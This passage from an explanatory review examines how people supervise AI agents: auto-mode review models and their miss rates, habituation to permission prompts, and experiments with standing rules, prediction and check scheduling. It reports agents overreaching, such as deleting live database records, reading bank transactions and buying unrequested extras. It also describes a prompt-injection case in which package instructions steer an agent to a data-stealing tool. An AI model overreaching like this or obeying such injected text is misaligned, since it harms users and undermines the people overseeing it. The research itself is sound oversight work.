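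The review has two stages. A quick check, set to block uncertain cases, lets most actions through, and the model reasons at more length about the rest. If it still blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. The user learns of the block only if the agent asks, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' work. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the full two-stage review blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases of overreach, the full review missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

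In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. If the agent then tries to overwrite the project's recorded history, the reviewing model treats the request as permission. This failure occurs at the fourth step in the chain of five conditions, where someone has to judge whether the action matches the user's wishes. The developer could tell immediately whether it does, but only by reading the approval prompt.

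*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test, reports that auto mode missed considerably more than 17% on tasks with deliberately vague instructions, partly because it didn't check file edits.

Evidence from real use favours auto mode but is hard to interpret. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm and covers only flagged sessions.

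### A new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, whatever the plan. The same page recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Developers who follow this advice will see prompts mainly when a mistake would be serious. They may read the prompts more carefully because they are rare, or click through them as before.

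Anthropic benefits from the change because auto mode lets its agents work longer without waiting for anyone. The company says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic also commissioned the experiment, which tested its own product on commands it describes as clearly dangerous, and reviewing models are probably best at catching those. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but it might be much smaller for actions that are wrong only because of something the user knows.

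In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't work. But he points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Auto mode let through 11% of the planted dangerous commands, while the developers let through 86.4%, nearly eight times as many. People might run agents more when they no longer have to answer prompts, but dangerous attempts would have to rise nearly eightfold to cancel auto mode's advantage. The 25% increase in pull requests is far smaller than that. This comparison assumes that the rates for planted commands also hold for real ones, which nobody has shown.

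Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether its newest models could be hijacked in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a tool that sounds harmless but steals data. He doubts that any reviewing model could recognise this, and would rather keep the agent away from data and tools that could do harm.

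### Lapsed attention or a better strategy?

Before the default changed, developers had to choose to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping.

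Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This fits a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), in which 57% of 203 developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The change would also be sensible, since developers can often repair a mistake in code afterwards.

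People who pay no more attention than before could produce the same numbers. A new user who dislikes what the agent is doing can refuse the next prompt, but someone who has turned prompts off has to interrupt, so some interruptions may just replace refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each step.

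Interruptions are good evidence that people steer their agents, but weaker evidence that they guard against dangerous actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the most common reasons listed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

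Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. That may be appropriate, because most turns probably go well, but as with approval rates, nobody can tell without knowing how many turns needed an interruption.

Watching agents is also limited by how much a person can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at the company produce so much that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read it all. Anyone supervising several agents therefore has to choose what to look at.

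Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiment with planted commands supports this argument. But Anthropic counted the interruptions and not the harm they prevented, so we can't conclude that watching and interrupting catches more than approval prompts do.

### Careful with code, quick with prompts

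Developers' own accounts help explain how their attention fades. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of their survey respondents about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and some others may have become less careful without noticing or admitting it.

One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests all looked alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which cancelled out the time the agent was supposed to save. A third found it exhausting to read every request and approve it by hand.

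In the survey, 76.6% of developers said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. Giving some prompts more attention is reasonable when there are many, provided that the dangerous ones stand out. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were meant to be clearly dangerous, but most developers still approved them. Either people are less selective than they believe, or they decide which prompts deserve attention before they have read enough to judge.

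Carefulness does not seem to be a general trait among the developers Wu and colleagues studied, since those who checked an agent's code thoroughly were not clearly more careful about its actions. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

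Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how much bad news they hear and how many prompts they approve. Perhaps those who had heard of problems were more honest about their habits. Either way, the survey gives little reason to think that warning developers about agents will make them read prompts.

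Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines changed in each file, less often gave careless approval to four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It may also be that cautious people both read diffs and hesitate over commands, and a survey can't separate these explanations.

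Attention to code may fade too, though more slowly. For *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

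Yu and colleagues found that approval of agents' pull requests rose with the number of reviews a person had done rather than with the date, and that the pull requests didn't get smaller. This is some evidence against the explanation that the agents got better. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

The study leans towards habituation as the explanation for rising approval rates because the reviewers whose rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong approves the change and has little to comment on. The median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half, but this includes time the request spent waiting in a queue. Without a measure of the code's quality, the study can't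 show whether the extra approvals were mistakes. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) describes a more useful test, in which the team looks for the least human review time that doesn't lead to more incidents or reversed changes.

Even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests, far below the 97% approval rate for permission prompts. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since a reviewer can also leave a comment without deciding. But people who see agents' work every day evidently still object to it when they have the code and time to read it.

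### Commands that hide their effects

A permission prompt often gives the user much less information. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm by the agent, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. The researchers classed the user's review as one of the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, in 31 the prompt gave too little information, and a few involved both.

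Prompts typically show the command an agent proposes to run, but not what it will do to the user's files. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of code to check whether the file existed, replace the word and search for the result. It also included an option to stop being asked about that editing command in future. Short commands can be just as unhelpful. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what is in setup.py, the file it runs.

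Even developers experienced with approval prompts can't tell from a prompt what a script will do. They could open the script and read it, but doing so for every request would take longer than the work they had delegated. So when they approve a familiar-looking command, they are partly guessing from how such commands have turned out before. The guess is usually right, so the habit persists, but it fails when a familiar command does something new.

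The reports can't show how often reading the prompts carefully would have helped, since people rarely report the ones they refused. Some of those who had switched prompts off might have approved the harmful action even if prompted. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% ended in an unrecoverable partial or total loss.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen a list of the files it added, altered or deleted. The user answers one question about results instead of many about commands, which is closer to reading a diff. The agent also sees the effects of its commands. In eight of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage, and in the other three the user could still have rejected the changes. Reviewing changes can't help once an agent has read a sensitive file, such as one containing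 a password, so YoloFS still interrupts the user before such a read, but it asks about the file instead of showing the command.

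## Standing rules written by people who do not program

Most people who ask an agent to plan a trip can't read a shell command, so they need controls over consequences, such as spending money or deleting a file. A standing rule (a decision made in advance for a whole kind of action) can provide this in a few words that take no technical knowledge to understand, like "Never spend money." Such rules might also spare people from choosing between constant prompts and automated review they can barely control, which is the choice Michael and Roesner found in commercial agents.

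In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested standing rules in August 2026 with 113 people who don't work in software. Those who wrote rules blocked fewer overreaches than those who were asked to approve every action, mostly because their rules postponed the decisions and they then approved the overreaches.

### One day, three designs

Yan recruited US residents through UserTesting, an online research service, and paid them $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. The participants supervised a simulated assistant that sorted an inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening.

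The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride for 6:00 am, messaging a roommate and deleting a duplicate itinerary. The other seven were overreaches, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. A plain description of each action gave the amount, recipient or data involved, but not whether the action was part of the task.

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. For a second group of 44, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight routine ones run and referred ten to the user, including all seven overreaches. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, it couldn't block anything itself, so a person decided on every overreach in this group too. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well a model catches overreach on its own.

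The remaining 35 people first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, they chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never", with no option preselected. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the four categories and ran without a prompt.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
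|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaches blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Wanted actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | At most 97.1% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The 97.1% is an upper limit because "Never" rules alone stopped 11 of the group's 385 wanted actions, and any refusals at a prompt would lower the true figure. Yan reports that completion stayed high in all three groups, so the rule-writers' low block rate didn't come with a large gain in useful work.

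After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers' block rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). About 1.4 more overreaches per person went unblocked over the day. The rule-writers' block rate was also 14.5 points lower than the rate under automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

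The first group's results are encouraging about people new to agents. Participants refused about 60% of the overreaches but only about 6% of the wanted actions, so they could usually tell the two apart. The developers in Anthropic's experiment refused far fewer of the planted commands, but they had to read technical text partway through a coding session. The first group also answered only eighteen plainly worded requests in a few minutes, which left little time to grow used to them.

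### What the rules saved

The rule-writers saw about seven fewer prompts than the first group, but their own choices removed only about two. The other five would have been for routine actions that no category covered, so even someone who chose "Ask me first" for all four categories would have seen 13 prompts instead of 18.

Writing the rules took about half a minute, which offset most of the time saved by the missing prompts. After adjustment, rule-writers spent an average of 12.9 seconds less in total than the first group, but the interval runs from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more. Yan expects the saving to grow with use, since people write the rules once but would otherwise face prompts every day. That seems right if people don't have to keep revising their rules.

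The rules themselves settled little. The first three rows below follow from the totals that Yan reports.

| Kind of action | Ask me first | Do it automatically | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money | 31 | 1 | 3 |
| Send or publish information | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| Delete something | 29 | 5 | 1 |
| Access private information | 23 | 2 | 10 |
| All rules | 114 | 10 | 16 |

Sixteen of the 35 people chose "Ask me first" for everything. A rule-writer's protection therefore depended mainly on what they did when the prompt appeared:

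P(blocked) = P("Never") + P("Ask me first") × P(refused | asked)

The 35 people in the group faced seven overreaches each, or 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them. "Ask me first" rules prompted people about another 199, of which they refused 66. In total, 97 of the 245 overreaches were blocked, or 39.6%.

The other 148 overreaches ran. "Do it automatically" rules let only 15 of them through, and a person approved the other 133. All but two of the rule-writers approved at least one.

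Rule-writers would have blocked about 61% of the overreaches if they had refused prompts as often as the first group did. But this comparison is unfair to them, because only some of them received the prompts.

### Reading the bank transactions

In one case of overreach, the assistant tried to read the user's recent bank transactions. In the group that reviewed every action, 12 of 34 people allowed it (35%). Among the rule-writers who saw the same prompt, 15 of 23 allowed it (65%), so writing rules seems to have nearly doubled the approval rate.

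The 23 who saw the prompt weren't typical of the whole group, however, because the assistant didn't ask the ten who had chosen "Never" for private information or the two who had chosen "Do it automatically". The first group presumably also included people who would have chosen "Never", but they saw the prompt, so their refusals counted. The assistant read the transactions for 17 of the 35 rule-writers (49%): the 15 who approved it and the two who had allowed it in advance. On this count, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 13, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

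By a rough calculation, selection could explain about a third of the original 30-point gap. This assumes that about ten of the 34 people in the first group would have chosen "Never" and two "Do it automatically", and that all 12 answered the prompt accordingly. That leaves ten of the group's 12 approvals among the other 22 people, an approval rate of 45%. The gap between those 22 and the 23 rule-writers who saw the prompt is then 20 points.

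*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) explains the general problem with an imaginary civics class that makes students more likely to vote. After the class, a researcher compares turnout between students who took it and students who didn't, but looks only at those with little interest in politics. The students who are still uninterested after taking the class are the hardest to persuade, while the uninterested students who didn't take it include some it would have won over. The class can then appear to lower turnout. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals made this mistake by sorting or adjusting their data by something the experiment could have changed.

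Yan warns that the approval rates at prompts have this weakness. The block rates avoid it because they include everyone. The table below shows the share of people for whom each overreach ran. The last column also includes the cases that ran automatically and covers all 35 rule-writers.

| Overreach | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules, those prompted | Standing rules, everyone |
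|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% | 94% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% | 57% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% | 63% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% | 49% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% | 49% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% | 57% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% | 54% |

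Selection inflates the rule-writers' figures most for private information, where "Never" was most popular. It lowers their figure for the timesheet, because five people had allowed deletions in advance. But even when everyone is counted, each of the seven overreaches ran more often for rule-writers than for either of the other groups, which selection can't explain.

### Why did rule-writers say yes more often?

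Tiredness is an unlikely cause, since rule-writers saw fewer prompts than people who approved every action. They don't seem to have rushed either. They took about nine seconds per prompt, compared with about eight for the other group, although the other group's average includes more easy requests.

Writing rules may have made people feel safe. In one experiment, Brandimarte and colleagues told 132 students that their survey answers would form profiles on a new campus website. Half heard that the site would publish every profile, and the others heard that it would publish a random half. The second group ran less risk but had less control over what appeared, and they answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. If people guard themselves less when they feel in control, someone who has just written four rules might approve requests more freely.

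The ratings in Yan's experiment give this explanation little support. Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three designs. Rule-writers didn't differ reliably from either other group in how much control they felt, how sure they were of their choices, or how well informed they felt about what each decision allowed. A single rating at the end could miss a brief feeling of safety during the task, but the ratings show that people can feel just as much in control with a design that lets more overreaches through.

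The wording of the rule may also have changed how people judged each request. Someone who must approve every action has to work out whether it belongs to the task, while someone who has chosen "Ask me first" for spending expects the assistant to propose purchases and may consider only whether $12 for insurance sounds reasonable. This is a guess, because Yan didn't ask people for their reasons, but an experiment could test it by changing the wording of the prompts.

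Another concern is that people were assigned to groups at random only at first. Only 16 of the first 94 people in the analysis were in the standing-rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others. Yan then recruited more people for that group alone. The gaps were larger among the first 94 (25.0 points from the first group and 19.0 from automated review), so the extra recruitment didn't create the result.

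The initial imbalance is harder to dismiss. A split of 34, 44 and 16 would be surprising if the app gave each design an equal chance. The analysis includes only people who finished, and some may have quit at the extra step of writing rules. If the more cautious people quit, those who remained would approve more regardless of the design.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of writing rules, because the designs Yan compares differed in when people made decisions, how much each decision covered and which actions led to a prompt. It provides fairly good evidence that this set of four rules protected people less than approving every action did, but weak evidence about why.

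### Is it a mistake to approve a useful extra?

When the assistant asked people whether it could call the airport, nine in ten said yes. Yan counts the call as an overreach because it went beyond the task, but it cost nothing and might have prevented a missed flight. Many people would thank a human assistant for offering. A user who reads a request and agrees to it has arguably extended the task, in which case nothing has gone wrong.

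This objection weakens the block rate as a measure of harm, but the designs still differ. With the airport call excluded, people who approved every action blocked 68% of overreaches, those with automated review blocked 60% and rule-writers blocked 45%. The gap between the first group and the rule-writers is slightly wider than when the call is included. The other six actions are also harder to defend as harmless favours. Strangers can learn from a public post about a trip that someone's home may be empty, and nobody can restore a permanently deleted timesheet.

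People's earlier answers are some evidence that they approved actions they hadn't wanted. Before the simulated day, everyone answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Rule-writers who had answered "Never" to a question were later prompted to approve the matching overreach 56 times, and they approved it 24 times. Of the 35 rule-writers, 17 did this at least once.

A change of mind isn't necessarily an error. For example, the earlier question about an optional add-on gave no price, while the prompt specified a $12 policy. People may also be unsure how risky an action is and judge it differently each time. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) concludes from an online field experiment that people's privacy choices seem inconsistent because they are uncertain about risk, not because they are tempted.

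Participants also had nothing to lose, because the bank account and the $12 were invented. They supervised errands they had read about rather than requests they had made themselves. They may have approved some extras because they didn't clearly remember what the task included, or because refusing seemed pointless. This probably lowered the block rates in all three groups, so none of those rates is a good estimate of how well people would protect their own money. It is less likely to have caused the difference between the groups.

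### Wanting a say without settling the matter

The eight questions, two for each category, also show how people turned their preferences into rules. For money, one question described a small fee needed for something the user had requested, and the other described an optional extra that the assistant proposed to buy. Rule-writers answered the two questions differently in 66 of 140 cases, and in 53 of those they wrote an "Ask me first" rule.

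Choosing "Ask me first" makes sense when someone wants the assistant to pay for the ride but not the lounge pass, since neither "Never" nor "Do it automatically" allows that. Outside private information, people's "Never" rules blocked 11 overreaches and 11 wanted actions. The questions may also have pushed people towards "Ask me first", because respondents had just seen pairs of cases that no single rule could handle well.

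But mixed feelings don't explain every such rule. In 22 cases, someone had answered both questions in a category with "Never" or both with "Do it automatically", yet the person set the matching rule in only 11 of them. For private information, both questions and both actions in the simulated day were about something the user hadn't requested, yet 23 of 35 people still wanted the assistant to ask. If all 35 had chosen "Never" there, the group's block rate would have risen from 39.6% to 54.3%, without stopping any action that the task required.

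Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. Someone can dislike the idea of an assistant reading their messages without wanting to forbid it in every future case. "Ask me first" postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious compromise between the other two answers. How well it protects the user depends on how they feel, and how carefully they read, when the prompt appears.

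"Ask me first" also doesn't show whether a person would usually agree or refuse. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey in which 203 Americans set permissions for an imagined assistant using four answers: always share, yes but ask next time, no but ask next time, and never share. That scale separates people who would usually agree from people who would usually refuse, whereas both would choose "Ask me first" in Yan's experiment. An agent could use this information to describe a prompt as an exception to the user's usual wishes.

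Research on older systems suggests that people are right to distrust their own rules. Mazurek and Klemperer (2011) had people spend a week using a simulated system that asked them about requests for access to files as the requests arose. Their decisions depended on the situation in ways that are hard to write down beforehand, which is a reason to ask people at the time of the request. A study of location sharing summarised in *ConXsense* (2013) found that people's rules were correct only 59% of the time, and 65% after they had seen the results and revised the rules. Reusing an earlier answer also causes errors. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, phones that repeated a user's first answer to a permission request got about one in seven later decisions wrong.

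Putting off the decision has a drawback too. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) reports that people trying to change their habits with software made its interventions easier over time, while expecting to make them harder again soon. The paper suggests asking people in advance how strict they will want the software to be, because temptation affects choices made in the moment more. A firm rule about private messages could similarly protect an agent's user, if they are willing to write one.

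People may be more willing to set a standing rule when it is narrow. In a test reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions when it applied only within a stated boundary, but in 13.3% when it covered everything a tool could do. A rule such as "message my roommate without asking" permits much less than a rule about all messages.

People also need help to notice what their rules leave out. In *Sketch-Based Access Control*, Monteiro and Das (2026) first asked 14 people to draw rules for the cameras, microphones and other devices in a simulated office. Many struggled to decide what they wanted, and one said that who should get what data "isn't really a thing I commonly think about". Cards describing possible misuse helped participants notice concerns they had missed, such as what a thermostat can reveal.

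Monteiro and Das then built a system that turns a drawing into rules, points out gaps and tests the rules on short scenarios, such as a guest trying to view the front camera at 11 pm. Another 14 people used it on access decisions from their own lives, and their rules became more complete as they used it. Yan similarly proposes showing people sample actions before they choose a rule, with an estimate of how many prompts "Ask me first" will produce. Neither study tested whether such previews help people block more of an agent's overreaches.

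### From a tool's description to "spend money"

These rules work only if software can recognise which tools spend money. Developers write tool names and descriptions for programmers and models, and agents can discover new tools while they work. The Model Context Protocol lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post warns that these labels are only hints, and that an agent's software must not rely on them unless the tool comes from a server it trusts.

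Yan therefore built a program that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent discovers a tool, a language model reads the tool's name, description and list of inputs. It labels what the tool does (for example, read, delete, send or spend), what sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. The program stores the labels and looks up the user's rules each time the agent calls the tool. If several rules apply, the program applies the strictest. If the model is unsure, the program prompts the user.

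To check the labels, three people independently classified 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. The model identified the main action correctly for 90% of these and every action for 69%. On the full set of 120, it got every action right for 72.5% of the tools, compared with 43% for a search for words such as "delete".

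The errors matter most for firm rules. When Yan simulated "Never" rules, the program missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels on different runs, while its labels for ten clear tools never changed.

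These tests used honest descriptions. A malicious developer could describe a tool that deletes files as one that organises them, and the program couldn't check. The program also labels each tool as a whole, so it can't distinguish a tool's harmless uses from its risky ones. Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

None of these errors affected the 35 rule-writers, because Yan had categorized every action by hand. This simplified the experiment but made the rules look tidier than they would be in practice. Searching the inbox for trip confirmations belonged to no category, so it ran even for the ten people who had chosen "Never" for private information. A program that classified the inbox as private would have blocked the search, and the assistant couldn't have found their flights.

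## Asking less often, or at a better moment

Most people in Yan's experiment used their standing rules to postpone decisions, so they kept getting prompts. Other designs are meant to save users' attention by predicting their answers, scheduling checks where a mistake would waste the most time, or letting one approval cover similar actions later.

### Predicting what the user would say

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a model that decides for the user whether an agent may share a piece of personal data. They took the model's examples of real decisions from their survey of 203 Americans, which is the four-answer survey that *PrivacySIM* describes. Each person answered 20 permission questions, such as whether a tax tool could have their Social Security number. Five included data that the task didn't need.

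People's answers depended on the kind of errand and the tool involved. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. For travel, they chose it for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar but only 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans. Older people gave fewer permanent permissions, and people who knew AI well gave more.

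People's beliefs about what the task needed also strongly affected what they shared. They shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the task needed it, and still shared it 38% of the time when they realised it didn't. Nobody gave exactly the right permissions throughout.

The predictor combines collaborative filtering with a language model. Collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products, estimates a person's answer from those of people who made similar choices before. It can't handle a kind of data that nobody has been asked about, so the language model makes the final prediction. The language model receives the user's past decisions, age range, education, gender, and views on AI and privacy, along with the collaborative filter's highest-confidence estimates. It predicts "allow" or "deny" and gives a confidence score.

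The table shows how the predictions improved as the model saw more of a user's answers. The last row is a simple comparison, calculated from the 5,244 approvals among the 7,563 test decisions.

| Answers available from this user | Correct predictions | Approvals predicted as refusals | Refusals predicted as approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 34.3% | 30.6% |
| From 1–4 questions | 77.7% | 20.9% | 25.4% |
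| From 4–16 questions | 85.1% | 14.8% | 15.2% |
| No model, allow everything | 69.3% | 0% | 100% |

For a new user, the model is slightly less accurate than a rule that allows everything. But that rule would share all the data people wanted to withhold, while the model would protect about 70% of it. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to safety here, for the same reason the approval rate is.

A short history of one to four questions raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Answering them takes longer than the number suggests, because a question could cover several pieces of data, each with its own decision.

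Wu and colleagues also report that the model was 94.4% accurate when it was confident, but it was that confident about only 25.9% of requests. Out of 20 requests, it would decide about five and leave 15 to the user.

Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the test included only "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of the answers on average. In the rest, people wanted the assistant to ask again, presumably often because their decision depended on something the question left out.

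The model also did worst on some of the data people care about most. It correctly predicted every decision about fitness goals but only 59.1% of those about payment details, where it predicted refusal for 87.5% of the requests people had allowed. Wrongly refusing is safer than wrongly allowing, but it would stop an agent from paying for a ride the user wanted.

A questionnaire at sign-up is unlikely to solve the newcomer's problem. *PrivacySIM* tested how well nine language models could predict the answers of 1,000 people from five surveys, including this one, without being shown any of those people's past decisions. Giving the models a person's experience with AI and attitudes to privacy raised accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points on average. The best model matched 40.4% of answers, but this isn't comparable with 66.9% because most questions had four or five possible answers.

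### Does it help to predict a careless answer?

Someone might let an agent give a hotel their passport number because they wrongly believe the booking needs it. A system that predicted their approvals with 100% accuracy would share the number with the next hotel too, and the user would lose the chance to notice the mistake. People also approve requests when they are tired, and Salerno and colleagues warned that such approvals may not show what people want.

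Prediction could also help users by preserving decisions they made while paying attention. The survey's participants had just answered questions about privacy, and each permission question warned them that the agent might collect too much. A model trained only on such answers might still refuse risky requests in the third week, by which time the students in the app-store experiment were approving far more dangerous apps than at first.

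So it matters a great deal which answers the model learns from. A designer could use answers from an unhurried first session and ignore approvals given within a second of seeing the prompt. Wu and colleagues measured agreement with users' choices, so their results can't show whether this would protect anyone. Learning from a careful session also wouldn't correct an honest misunderstanding about the passport number.

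### Checking in the middle of a task

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) leave the decisions to the user but choose when to ask for them. They first watched eight people supervise three agents, including Manus and ChatGPT's agent mode. Participants checked the final result and, if it looked wrong, reviewed the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point.

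Seven of the eight people disliked finding out about mistakes only at the end. Being able to interrupt didn't solve this, because six of them said they didn't know when to look.

The scheduling model weighs the time a check takes against the time a late discovery wastes. If the user has checked everything up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*, the expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = C + P(no mistake) × R(j) + Σ P(first mistake at step m) × (D + F + A + R(m − 1))

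Here C is the time the check takes, D the time to find the mistake, F the time to explain the correction and A the agent's time to redo the work. R is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. The sum covers every step from *i* + 1 to *j*. D grows with the number of steps to look through, and A grows with how long the agent kept working after its mistake. The software finds the quickest schedule by working backwards from the last step.

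As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose an errand has six steps, and the agent takes 20 seconds to redo each one. A check takes the user 10 seconds, and looking for a mistake takes another 5 seconds per step. The agent makes at most one mistake, and the user checks the corrected work again. The table gives the extra seconds after the agent's first attempt, excluding the time to explain the correction, which is the same for both schedules.

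| Step that goes wrong | One check, after step 6 | Checks after steps 3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| Step 2 | 130 | 80 |
| Step 5 | 85 | 80 |

If step 2 goes wrong, the agent has to redo five steps when the user checks only at the end, but only two when the user checks after step 3.

If each step has a 90% chance of going right, the extra time averages about 58 seconds with one check and 49 with two. At 99%, it averages 16 seconds with one check and 24 with two, so the middle check wastes time. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a 16-step image-editing task. The best schedule checked nearly every step when each step was at most 70% reliable, but checked only once, at the end, when each step was 99% reliable.

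The model assumes that results are clearly right or wrong and that the user always spots a wrong one. Both assumptions sometimes failed even in the small study. In the hotel task, the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, which some travellers would prefer, and people failed to identify a mistake in five of the study's 40 trials.

The model also takes only time into account, so an email sent to the wrong person counts as no worse than a badly cropped photograph if both take equally long to redo. For the airport ride, the check belongs just before the payment, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks for actions like payments.

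### Faster, and popular, but at catching what?

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. The 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping basket, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task under both schedules. The content was different each time, but the mistake was in the same place.

Tasks took an average of 264.70 seconds with one check at the end and 228.86 seconds with the scheduled checks, or 13.5% less. Almost all of the time saved was in tasks where the mistake came early, which the scheduled checks shortened by about 29%. They shortened tasks by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle and lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late.

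This comparison covers only tasks with a planted mistake. The researchers assumed that an agent gets each of the eight steps in a shopping task right 87.5% of the time. At that rate, about a third of tasks would have no mistake (0.875⁸ ≈ 0.34), and extra checks would only slow those down. The saving in ordinary use would therefore be smaller, and would shrink further as agents improve.

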